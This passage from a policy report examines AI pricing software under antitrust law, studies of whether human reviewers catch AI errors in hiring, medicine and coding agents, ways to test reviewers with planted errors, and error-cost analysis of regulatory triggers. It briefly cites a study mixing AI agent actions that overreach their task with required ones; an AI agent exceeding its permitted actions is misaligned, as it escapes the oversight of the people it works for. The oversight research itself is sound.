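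The law's breadth has caused a constitutional problem. RealPage sued, and by the end of September 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan had temporarily blocked the law. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge considered RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment. Human discretion may help the vendor here, because a recommended rent that the landlord is free to reject looks like advice, which is a kind of speech. That argument would be harder to make for software that put the new rent straight into the lease.

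California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, starts with an even broader definition but makes less conduct illegal. A "common pricing algorithm" is any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The law applies to all industries, and the definition does not distinguish public from private data. But using such an algorithm is illegal only when it is part of an agreement to restrain trade or when someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price or term.

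The Las Vegas hotels' software would probably count as a common pricing algorithm because it used competitors' public prices. In *Gibson*, however, the hotels had not agreed among themselves, and the guests did not allege that the hotels had coerced anyone. RealPage's advisers are a harder case because AB 325 doesn't define coercion. A court would have to decide whether it includes demanding written reasons for an override or complaining to the employee's manager.

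Whether a vendor coerces its clients is a better test of their discretion than how often they override its software, since override rates are as hard to interpret for property managers as for recruiters. But it has the same weakness as any test of the relationship between a vendor and its clients, because landlords who are happy to earn more don't have to be coerced into following the software's prices.

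AB 325 also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit. A plaintiff under California's antitrust law must still allege a plausible agreement but doesn't have to include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. This moves some of the factual inquiry to a later stage, when the plaintiff may be able to see the vendor's records.

### The evidence on rents

None of these court rulings established whether the software raised rents. The student renters cited a statistical analysis of four cities, which estimated that buildings using RealPage's student product overcharged by 10.9% on average in one month. That estimate comes from one side in a lawsuit, and it would be misleading if landlords tended to adopt the software in buildings that were becoming more desirable for other reasons. RealPage made a smaller claim in its marketing, that the student product raised users'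 revenue by 3% to 7% relative to the market.

The most informative study is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, first circulated in 2023. They worked out by hand which property managers had adopted pricing software and when, combined this with data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019, and compared buildings that used the software with others in the same market.

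Some of the results support the vendors. Rents in buildings with the software rose more than elsewhere when demand was strong and fell more when demand was weak, as they should if landlords have better information. However, rents were higher in markets where more landlords used the software, even in buildings without it. This could mean landlords were coordinating, but adoption may also have spread fastest in markets where rents were already rising.

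To distinguish between these explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily renters switch between buildings. They used the estimates to compare a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit with one in which landlords using the software maximise their joint profit. The second model fitted the data better. Under that model, coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in roughly 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year.

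The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate in December 2024, putting the cost at $70 a month for the average affected apartment and $3.8 billion for all renters in 2023. These estimates come from a model of how much coordination would add to rents, so they can't show whether landlords were coordinating.

These estimates are far apart. On a rent of $1,500, an extra $25 is less than 2%, compared with the 10.9% that the student renters alleged. The Calder-Wang and Kim study is the best of the three because it tests for coordination instead of assuming it, but its result still depends on a model of how renters choose apartments. It is good evidence that the software sometimes harms renters, but it falls well short of showing that shared pricing software almost always does, which is roughly what *Leegin* would require for a new per se rule.

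### Choosing the right feature

Judges and legislators have tried several ways of recognising harmful pricing software by its form. Whether staff can reject the software's recommendations has been the least useful sign. That discretion helped landlords in Tennessee avoid the per se rule, although the software could have raised rents substantially even if staff rejected one recommendation in five. The use of competitors' private data is a better sign of danger because it is part of how the harm would happen. With that data, a vendor can recommend a higher rent knowing what the building's competitors are really charging.

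Even so, a trigger based on private data would miss some harmful software. In *A General Framework for Analyzing the Effects of Algorithms*, Gal and Padilla (2024) describe pricing algorithms that learn from how competitors reacted to earlier prices. Such software could learn from public prices that discounting is unprofitable. Gal and Padilla argue that competition law rests on assumptions about human behavior, and that when sophisticated algorithms make the decisions, those assumptions will often lead the law to miss more harm and, in fewer cases, to condemn more harmless conduct. This is a reason to keep an effects test available for software that doesn't use private data.

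If the drafter of a hiring law wants to rely on a formal feature, they should also choose one that helps cause the harm, such as training a model on biased past hiring decisions, rather than the recruiter's power to reject a score.

Requiring landlords to register their use of rent-pricing software, a lighter duty than a ban, could also have settled some of these questions sooner. RealPage acquired its first such product in 2002, but two decades later Calder-Wang and Kim still had to work out for themselves which landlords used the software. With a register, economists could have begun comparing rents years earlier, and no judge would have had to decide first whether the software was harmful.

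## Checking whether human review reduces harm

A law that exempts systems with a careful human reviewer assumes that the reviewer reduces harm. Researchers have tested this assumption on recruiters, lenders, doctors and programmers, with very mixed results.

To find out what a reviewer contributes, researchers have to compare the model alone with the model and reviewer together. Many experiments instead compare people with and without AI, which shows whether the AI helps them. A small improvement from review also isn't enough to justify an exemption. If a recruiter catches a third of a hiring model's mistakes, applicants are better off than they would be with the model alone, but the other two-thirds still affect them, so the review is a poor reason to excuse the employer from keeping records.

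### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restricted decisions that machines make alone, others let officials use their discretion, and the most demanding required "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can recognise a bad recommendation, whereas most research finds that people can't do so reliably.

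Green gives examples of people trusting software too much and of people overruling it badly. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they really were. When American judges overruled risk scores, they often did so to detain defendants whom the software had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

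Green adds that ineffective oversight can itself cause harm. Officials may adopt a poor algorithm because they expect staff to correct it, then blame the staff when they don't. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency could use an algorithm only after publishing evidence that the planned oversight works and winning public approval.

Green acknowledges some evidence in favor of human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a screening algorithm. Even a reviewer who misses most errors may still do some good, and experiments could measure how much.

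### Recruiters and lenders with a biased model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is close to this report's hiring example. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying money. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

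About a third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias about nationality.

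Yet the participants did not defer much to the models. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. They did not find automation bias, or excessive deference to a machine.

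These reviewers constantly disagreed with the model, which a regulator would have taken as a good sign of independence. They probably reduced the effect of its bias, since always following the generic model would have favoured men more strongly. But they also ignored much of its useful advice and added their own preferences. German and Italian reviewers each tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

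The task was artificial, because participants saw only six facts about each applicant. A recruiter with a full application might notice something the model had missed, and participants said in interviews that this was how they could help most. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so they might not correct a biased model if the company was happy with it.

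### Clinicians reading scans

Medical experiments have the advantage that researchers can often establish the right answer. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to check 200 knee scans for torn ligaments. Every clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI and once without, with a 14-day break between. The researchers randomised which came first.

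Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. Those who did not specialise in sports medicine improved most, from 79.0% to 95.5%. Across 8,000 readings, AI led clinicians to correct 833 diagnoses they had got wrong alone, but also to get 132 wrong that they had got right alone. Those 132 made up 45.5% of the 290 errors clinicians made with AI.

In the same readings, the AI's own diagnosis was right about 91% of the time, so on its own it would have made roughly 730 errors. The clinicians using it made 290, or 60% fewer. Human review reduced harm in this case, and the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone.

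The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes, displayed its confidence in each diagnosis, and told them not to rely on it completely. Even so, when the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly alone, it misled the clinician about a quarter of the time. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

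Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of this tendency, known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough. They also point out that the duty falls on the provider, although the way a deployer organises the work can cause automation bias too.

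Reviewers can do much worse than the knee clinicians did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

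Differences in preparation may explain part of the gap between the two experiments' results. The knee clinicians had seen the AI fail before they started, whereas the radiologists had seen it succeed ten times in a row. An employer that introduces a hiring model with an enthusiastic demonstration may be putting its recruiters in the radiologists' position.

### People supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out many steps, such as writing and testing a program, before anyone looks at the result, so its supervisor has much more to check than a single score. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to supervise a coding agent through six tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke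 one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). Legal tests of meaningful involvement mostly assess behaviour, such as whether a recruiter opened the application. But a reviewer who looks idle may be reviewing effectively. On tasks where participants fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, perhaps because they were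 reading and thinking, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it.

Seeing the agent fail may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. But if the pattern holds, reviewers will be least alert when a model has been performing well.

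Better displays don't necessarily make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with this display and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

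People may also get worse at supervising AI the longer they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who must approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and that people who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill to notice when it has gone wrong. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. If they are right, an employer that tests its recruiters only in the first month will overestimate how well they review later.

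### When people and AI do better together

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered more than a hundred experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on decisions but better on tasks that involved creating something. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI was not.

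Human review may not remain a safeguard as models improve, because the better a model becomes relative to its reviewer, the more likely the reviewer is to make the average decision worse. The meta-analysis covers experiments from 2023 or earlier, so its averages may not apply to current models.

Later medical studies show that AI can greatly help physicians. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians used written reports to classify deposits in neck arteries. A language model cut the junior physicians' most common error from 88 cases to 21, although 33 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports a gain of 42.6 points for emergency specialists looking for subtle cases of collapsed lung.

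But such gains are not guaranteed. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards.

These studies show how much AI can improve on unaided doctors, which helps a hospital decide whether to buy it. They provide less evidence on whether doctors can correct a faulty AI's mistakes. The knee experiment is more helpful there because its figures allow both comparisons. It shows that review can be effective, at least where reviewers are skilled and the scan contains most of the information they need. Hiring is less favourable to review, because an application is weaker evidence of how someone will perform in a job than a scan is of a knee's condition.

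### What a reviewer needs

Time per case is the easiest condition to check. A recruiter with 40 applications a day has 12 minutes for each if they fill an eight-hour day, but only 90 seconds if she sets aside an hour. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be time spent repairing the code. The knee clinicians took 9.4 seconds per scan with AI and 14.0 without it, yet were more accurate with it. A minimum time would therefore rule out reviews that are too short to work, but wouldn't prove that longer ones do.

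Reviewers also need to form their own opinion before they see the model's output. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision first. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), clinicians diagnosed prostate scans, then saw the AI's prediction and made a final decision. A recruiter could do the same, but judging every application without the score first would remove much of the reason for buying the model. Doing this for a random sample would take less time and would show how much the scores influence the recruiter.

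Reviewers need authority to override a model, but that authority alone doesn't ensure that they correct it well. The judges Green describes had the authority they needed. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could choose whomever they liked, but still asked for better guidance on when to reject the AI's advice.

Feedback seems to help. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, because they almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

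Explanations do not reliably protect reviewers from biased AI predictions. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points, to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. This is a serious problem for any hiring law modelled on the FDA's criterion, because such a law would exempt software that lets recruiters review the basis for each score.

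Another approach is to hide the model's advice when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that withholding those outputs would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated this from existing readings rather than testing it on clinicians. Researchers have generally recommended more remedies than they have tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the reviews it covered mostly presented remedies as recommendations or design principles, without pooling evidence on whether they worked.

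### Why an override rate proves little

How often people reject a model's results doesn't show whether their review reduces harm, though regulators may rely on this figure because it is easy to collect. Suppose two employers each receive 10,000 applications, and recruiters at each override 200 of the model's results, or 2%. Employer A has a good model and attentive recruiters. Employer B has a poor model, and its recruiters miss most of the errors and change one right result to a wrong one for every error they correct.

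| | Employer A | Employer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong results from the model | 400 | 2,000 |
| Wrong results the recruiter corrects | 180 | 100 |
| Right results the recruiter spoils | 20 | 100 |
| Total overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong results after review | 240 | 2,000 |

Employer A's and Employer B's recruiters have the same override rate, but Employer A's recruiter reduces the number of errors by 40%, while Employer B's has no effect on the number.

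The problem is that the override rate combines three unknown quantities. Let *e* be the share of the model's results that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results that the recruiter corrects, and *f* the share of right results that the recruiter spoils. Then:

- override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*
- reduction in the error rate = *e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

A low override rate could mean that the model is accurate (a small *e*) or that the recruiter is passive (a small *d*). A high rate is no more reassuring, because the recruiter could be overriding good results. If a law required a minimum rate, recruiters could meet it by overriding at random.

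The second formula also helps explain why review tends to backfire when the model is better than the reviewer. Review reduces errors only if *d* divided by *f* exceeds (1 − *e*) divided by *e*. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the recruiter must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. This treats all errors as equally bad, but a recruiter who prevents a few grave errors could be worth having even if they cause a larger number of trivial ones.

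### Testing the reviewer

To estimate *d* and *f*, an employer needs cases where it knows the right answer, which it can create by planting errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, making them wrong but not absurd. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a similar method for agents, mixing 7 actions that go too far with 11 that the task requires.

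The hiring employer could run its own test in four steps:

1. Ask two experienced recruiters to judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores, and keep those on which they agree.
2. Reverse the model's result on 100 of these, and mix them into the recruiter's ordinary work over a year. That is about two a week.
3. Count how many planted errors the recruiter catches, and how many correct results in the rest of the sample the recruiter overturns.
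4. Correct any planted errors that the recruiter misses before applicants receive a letter.

In the example, Employer A's recruiter should catch about 45 of the 100 planted errors and Employer B's about 5. The first figure could easily vary by ten either way by chance, but the difference between the two recruiters would still be clear. The planted errors have to be plausible, since the coding experiment showed that people handle obvious failures much better than silent ones. They should also be fairly rare, because a recruiter who sees a mistake every few minutes may stay unusually alert.

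Planted errors work less well for testing whether review catches discrimination, because a biased rejection can look reasonable on its own. The employer should also compare the rates at which men and women pass before and after the recruiter's review. If the gap is the same after the review, the recruiter is not correcting it. This comparison requires only the model's proposed results, the final decisions and data on applicants' gender.

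Neither method shows whether the experienced recruiters were right about who deserved to advance. Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a general obstacle to proving automation bias, since many decisions have no agreed correct answer. An employer could get better evidence by interviewing a random sample of applicants whom the model and recruiter had rejected, without telling the interviewers about the rejections. This would be expensive, and interviews are still an imperfect guide to job performance.

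*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test human oversight. An auditor can quickly confirm that a reviewer has had training and has a stop button, but a firm could pass that audit with ineffective oversight. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they need specialist staff, and their results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

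That is a sensible way to enforce an oversight duty, but an exemption needs stronger evidence than a checklist such as California's three conditions for human involvement. If legislators want to reward good review, they should require the employer to show that its recruiters catch errors under normal workloads, and to repeat the test when the model or the workload changes. The employer would still have to keep the model's proposed results alongside the final decisions, because otherwise nobody could check whether the review still worked.

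## Estimating the cost of covering too much or too little

If a law made every employer test whether its recruiters catch planted errors, regulators would learn far more than from an organisation chart. But many employers with harmless models would pay for those tests too. Legislators need a way to compare this expense with the harm they would otherwise miss. Antitrust scholars have used such a method, usually called error-cost analysis, since the 1970s.

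### Adding up the costs

According to Baker's *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015), Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick brought the method into mainstream antitrust scholarship in 1979. They were writing about predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm cuts its prices until a rival gives up, then raises them. Ordinary competition also lowers prices, so a court that punishes too many price cuts will make firms afraid to compete. If it punishes too few, some firms will get away with driving out their rivals. Joskow and Klevorick proposed screening out cases with little risk of monopoly.

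In the best-known version, *The Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) argued that the legal system should minimise the sum of three costs: the harm from bad practices that escape condemnation, the loss when courts condemn or deter good ones, and the cost of running the system. For a trigger for AI oversight duties, these become the harm done by the systems it misses, the money that firms with harmless systems spend on compliance, and the cost of working out which systems it covers.

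Easterbrook also showed that when harmful conduct is rare, courts that are usually right can still condemn more harmless arrangements than harmful ones. If 5% of tying arrangements do harm and courts misjudge 10% of all cases, then out of 1,000 arrangements they would condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. These counts leave out how much damage each arrangement or wrongful condemnation does. If each harmful arrangement did ten times as much damage as a wrongful condemnation, the courts would still do more good than harm.

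An analyst also has to consider cases that never reach a regulator. Baker gives the example of a draconian penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Nobody would park there, so there would be no trials or wrongful convictions, but the penalty would also deter a doctor rushing to save a life. Similarly, a vendor that abandons a useful product because of an AI law will never appear in the regulator's files.

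### Why Easterbrook preferred false negatives

Easterbrook thought courts should err towards excusing conduct they don't understand, because most cooperation between firms is beneficial and an unfamiliar example is therefore probably harmless. He also argued that markets correct monopoly more readily than courts correct their own mistakes. High prices attract new competitors, while a practice that the Supreme Court has condemned is likely to stay condemned.

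The third reason is the size of the losses. If a practice saves $1 on each of 1,000 units, banning it costs society $1,000. If a monopolist instead raises its price by $2 and sells 50 fewer units, economists usually put the loss at about $50, which is half of $2 times 50. They count only the lost sales, because they treat the extra $1,900 that the other 950 buyers pay as a transfer to the seller.

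Easterbrook still saw a need for antitrust. He accepted that new competitors might take a long time to arrive, and he supported the per se rule against cartels. Later writers have applied his argument to technology. Manne and Wright (2010), in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, argue that economists and courts tend to treat new practices as monopolistic at first and discover their benefits later. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, apply the same preference for false negatives to large digital firms.

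### Baker's reply

Baker, a law professor at American University, accepts the method but disputes the assumptions that conservative scholars put into it, including the belief that market power fades faster than bad precedents. He cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust enforcers ended 80% of them, so many would presumably have lasted longer otherwise. The study covers only cartels that authorities caught, so it may miss some that collapsed quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that cartels soon fall apart.

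By comparison, the Supreme Court took ten years to overrule *Schwinn*, the bicycle case, and seven to abandon an overly lenient decision about coal producers. Lower courts can also narrow a bad precedent before the Supreme Court overrules it, and Congress can override it. Easterbrook's supporters could point to *Dr. Miles*, which banned minimum resale prices for 96 years. Baker answers that scholars still disagree about whether the decision was wrong, and that the Court soon gave manufacturers a way around it.

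Baker's most useful point for AI regulators is that when researchers find a practice rarely does harm, the practice may be safe, or the law may be deterring firms from using it harmfully. To tell which, researchers need to compare places or periods with and without the law.

Alexander MacKay and David Aron Smith made such an estimate for minimum resale prices after *Leegin*. They compared 15 states where the rule of reason probably applied with nine that probably kept a per se ban, across more than 1,000 categories of consumer products. Where prices and sales changed, prices were usually higher and sales lower in the states without the ban. The fall in sales suggests harm rather than better service. MacKay and Smith did not establish which manufacturers set minimum prices, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

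An AI regulator would face the same problem if audits found little bias in hiring models five years after a law took effect. It could find out whether the law was the reason by comparing those models with ones in a state without such a law, if employers there had kept records.

### Which AI harms correct themselves

A market can correct a harm only if the people who suffer it notice it and can take their business elsewhere. That is often true of AI products. If a writing assistant produces poor summaries, its users will try another. If a company's hiring model picks people who can't do the job, the company will find out within months.

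But the company won't find out about the good applicants whom the model rejected. Those applicants didn't choose the model, may not know why they failed, and can't avoid it if several employers buy from the same vendor. An employer that rejects good applicants does lose something, and a competitor might do better by hiring them, but this pressure is weak when every employer has plenty of applicants. When landlords share rent-pricing software, the market may even reward the harm, because landlords who charge more with the software have no reason to stop using it.

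AI laws have so far been easier to change than the precedents Easterbrook described. Colorado replaced its 2024 Act before the Act had applied to anyone, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months. But both changes relieved businesses. A company that pays for a needless audit knows what it cost and can complain to a legislator, while a rejected applicant usually knows too little to complain. The word "solely" has remained in European data protection law since 1995, even though the Commission was worried in 1992 about people deferring to computers. Legislators may therefore correct false positives faster than false negatives, the opposite of what Easterbrook expected.

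His argument still has some force where a duty is so heavy that firms give up on a product, because nobody can show legislators the benefits of software that was never launched. According to Deutscher, recent European and American platform rules and proposals take the opposite approach, allowing intervention against conduct that might do large-scale harm even if the harm is less likely than not. This makes sense for precautions, since people routinely insure against events that probably won't happen, but it is harder to justify for a ban.

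### Precautions before harm or payment after it

A legislature could also leave out the trigger and make firms pay for the damage they do. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works well when firms understand their risks better than a regulator does. Regulation works better when firms couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or when their victims probably wouldn't sue. Administrative cost, the fourth consideration, tends to favour liability because courts become involved only after somebody is hurt.

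For hiring models, these considerations conflict. The vendor and the employer know much more about the model than any regulator, and a large employer can afford to pay damages. But few rejected applicants will sue over a pattern they can't see. Suppose a biased model does $5m of harm that the employer could prevent for $0.3m. The employer has $2m available to pay damages, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that applicants will sue successfully. It expects to pay only $0.1m in damages, so it saves money by not fixing the model.

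Suppose a record-keeping duty raised the chance of a successful claim to 1 in 4. The employer's expected bill would rise to $0.5m, and it would do better to fix the model. The regulator wouldn't need to know how to fix it. The duty, which applies before the harm, would make liability work better. This fits Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which concludes that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little for regulation to be enough and liability is too easily escaped.

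Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, explain why firms might want some regulation. When courts make mistakes, the risk of being sued discourages useful activity. The government can reduce that risk by setting safety standards in advance and giving firms that comply lower penalties or, in some situations, no liability. It would be reasonable to offer this protection to an employer that had tested its model thoroughly, but not to one that had only posted a notice, so Colorado was right not to let notice serve as a defence.

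### A worked illustration

The following figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A law could impose an oversight duty on any of 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are harmful. The duty costs $0.1m for each harmless system it covers. Let *B* be the avoidable loss, in millions of dollars, from each harmful system that the law does not cover. This is the harm the duty would have prevented, minus the cost of complying.

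A form-based trigger covers 60% of the harmful systems and 20% of the harmless ones. Applying it costs $2,000 per system, because someone only has to check how the system is arranged. An effects-based trigger covers 80% of the harmful systems and 10% of the harmless ones, but each of the 1,000 systems needs a $40,000 assessment.

| Choice | Harmful systems missed | Harmless systems covered | Cost of applying the trigger | Total cost ($m) |
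| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No duty | 100 | 0 | None | 100*B* |
| Form-based trigger | 40 | 180 | $2m | 40*B* + 20 |
| Effects-based trigger | 20 | 90 | $40m | 20*B* + 49 |
| Cover every system | 0 | 900 | None | 90 |

The form-based trigger's $20m total consists of $18m in needless compliance and $2m for applying the test. Setting the options' totals equal in pairs shows where the cheapest option changes. Having no duty is cheapest when *B* is below about 0.33, or $330,000 per harmful system. The form-based trigger is cheapest from there up to 1.45, and the effects-based trigger is cheapest from 1.45 to 2.05. Above 2.05, covering every system is cheapest.

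The effects-based trigger is the cheapest option over only a narrow range of *B*, even though it is the more accurate of the two triggers on both counts. Of the $49m term in its total, $40m is the cost of assessing systems, most of which turn out to be harmless. Its advantage is largest when *B* is 1.75, where it costs $84m, compared with $90m for either the form-based trigger or full coverage. That advantage would disappear if each assessment cost $46,000 instead of $40,000. Assessing only the systems flagged by a cheap screen would save much of this money. The form-based trigger's 60% would fall if firms rearranged their paperwork to escape it.

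The choice between triggers often matters less than whether there is a duty at all. When *B* is 2, the three kinds of coverage cost between $89m and $100m, while having no duty costs $200m.

The results also depend heavily on how common harmful systems are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were harmful, *B* would have to exceed about 3.6 before the form-based trigger was worth having, and about 25 before the law should cover everything. Easterbrook's first reason is sound to that extent, but a low average rate of harm doesn't justify ignoring systems that look suspicious. Baker makes the same point about antitrust enforcers, who might leave a randomly chosen example of a practice alone but should investigate one that shows signs of harm.

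*B* is the hardest part to estimate. In the earlier hiring example, 300 fewer women than men advanced. If one in ten of those women would have got a job, and each lost $20,000 before finding similar work, their losses would total $0.6m. A duty that cost $0.1m and prevented half of this loss would give a *B* of 0.2, too low to justify any duty in this illustration. If the employer would otherwise have used the model for three years and paid for the duty only once, *B* would be 0.8, and the form-based trigger would be the cheapest choice. An economist might subtract the gains of the men who got these jobs, since they reduce the loss to society as a whole, but legislators who want to prevent discrimination would probably refuse to do so.

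### Cheap duties and expensive ones

The same 1,000 systems give very different answers when the price of the duty changes.

| Duty's cost per harmless system | Cheapest choice as *B* rises |
| --- | --- |
| $1,000 | No duty up to $9,000, then cover every system |
| $10,000 | No duty up to $63,000, form-based trigger up to $130,000, then cover every system |
| $100,000 | No duty up to $0.33m, form-based trigger up to $1.45m, effects-based trigger up to $2.05m, then cover every system |
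| $300,000 | No duty up to $0.84m, effects-based trigger up to $10.15m, then cover every system |

The first row might describe a duty to post a notice. Sorting harmful systems from harmless ones would then be wasteful, because even the form-based check costs more than the notice. This supports Australia's combination of a broad trigger and a light duty, as long as the notice does some good. A weaker duty also lowers *B*, which measures only the harm that the duty would prevent. If nobody reads the notice, it prevents no harm, and even $1,000 is too much. But a notice that led to one complaint and exposed a biased model could easily be worth more than $9,000.

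Precision matters more when a duty is expensive. The last row could describe a full independent audit, or a cheaper duty that makes some firms abandon useful software. If one in ten firms with harmless systems gave up a product worth $2m, the average cost of a false positive would rise from $0.1m to $0.3m. The form-based trigger would then never be the cheapest choice, because it covers twice as many harmless systems as the effects-based one.

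A law with several duties may therefore need several triggers. An employer could have to notify applicants whenever it used AI in hiring, but audit the system only if there was better evidence of danger. Colorado similarly requires employers to notify all applicants but to give an explanation only to those they reject.

### Who pays, and what money can't measure

This calculation gives equal weight to a dollar lost by an applicant and a dollar spent by an employer. When *B* is 0.3, having no duty costs $30m, all of it borne by the victims of harmful systems. The form-based trigger costs $32m, of which victims bear $12m and firms and regulators pay $20m. Choosing no duty therefore saves society $2m but leaves victims $18m worse off. A legislator who gave victims' losses even 12% more weight than a company's expenses would choose the trigger. Many people would give them more weight than that,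 because an applicant bears the loss of a job alone, while an employer can spread the cost of an audit over thousands of applications.

Irreversible harm makes an average like *B* misleading. If 99 harmful systems each cause a $0.1m loss and the hundredth causes a $500m disaster, the average is about $5.1m, which would justify covering every system. But regulators who had seen only the first 99 would estimate *B* at $0.1m and recommend no duty. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable when victims can recover or a firm can compensate them. Waiting is much less reasonable when the harm is death or a ruined life, because legislators can repeal an unnecessary duty later but can't undo the harm.

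Dignity is even harder to include in the calculation, which counts an accurate system as harmless even if it rejects people without any human judgment. Putting a price on the affront would not address the objection of anyone who accepts the dignity argument for "solely automated" triggers. Legislators who accept that argument can still use error costs, but only to compare triggers that cover every solely automated decision.

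## Checking that firms and regulators can apply the trigger

The worked illustration used assumed costs of $2,000 per system to apply a form-based trigger and $40,000 per system to apply an effects-based one. The real costs depend on who has to apply the trigger, what they can find out, and how soon they need an answer.

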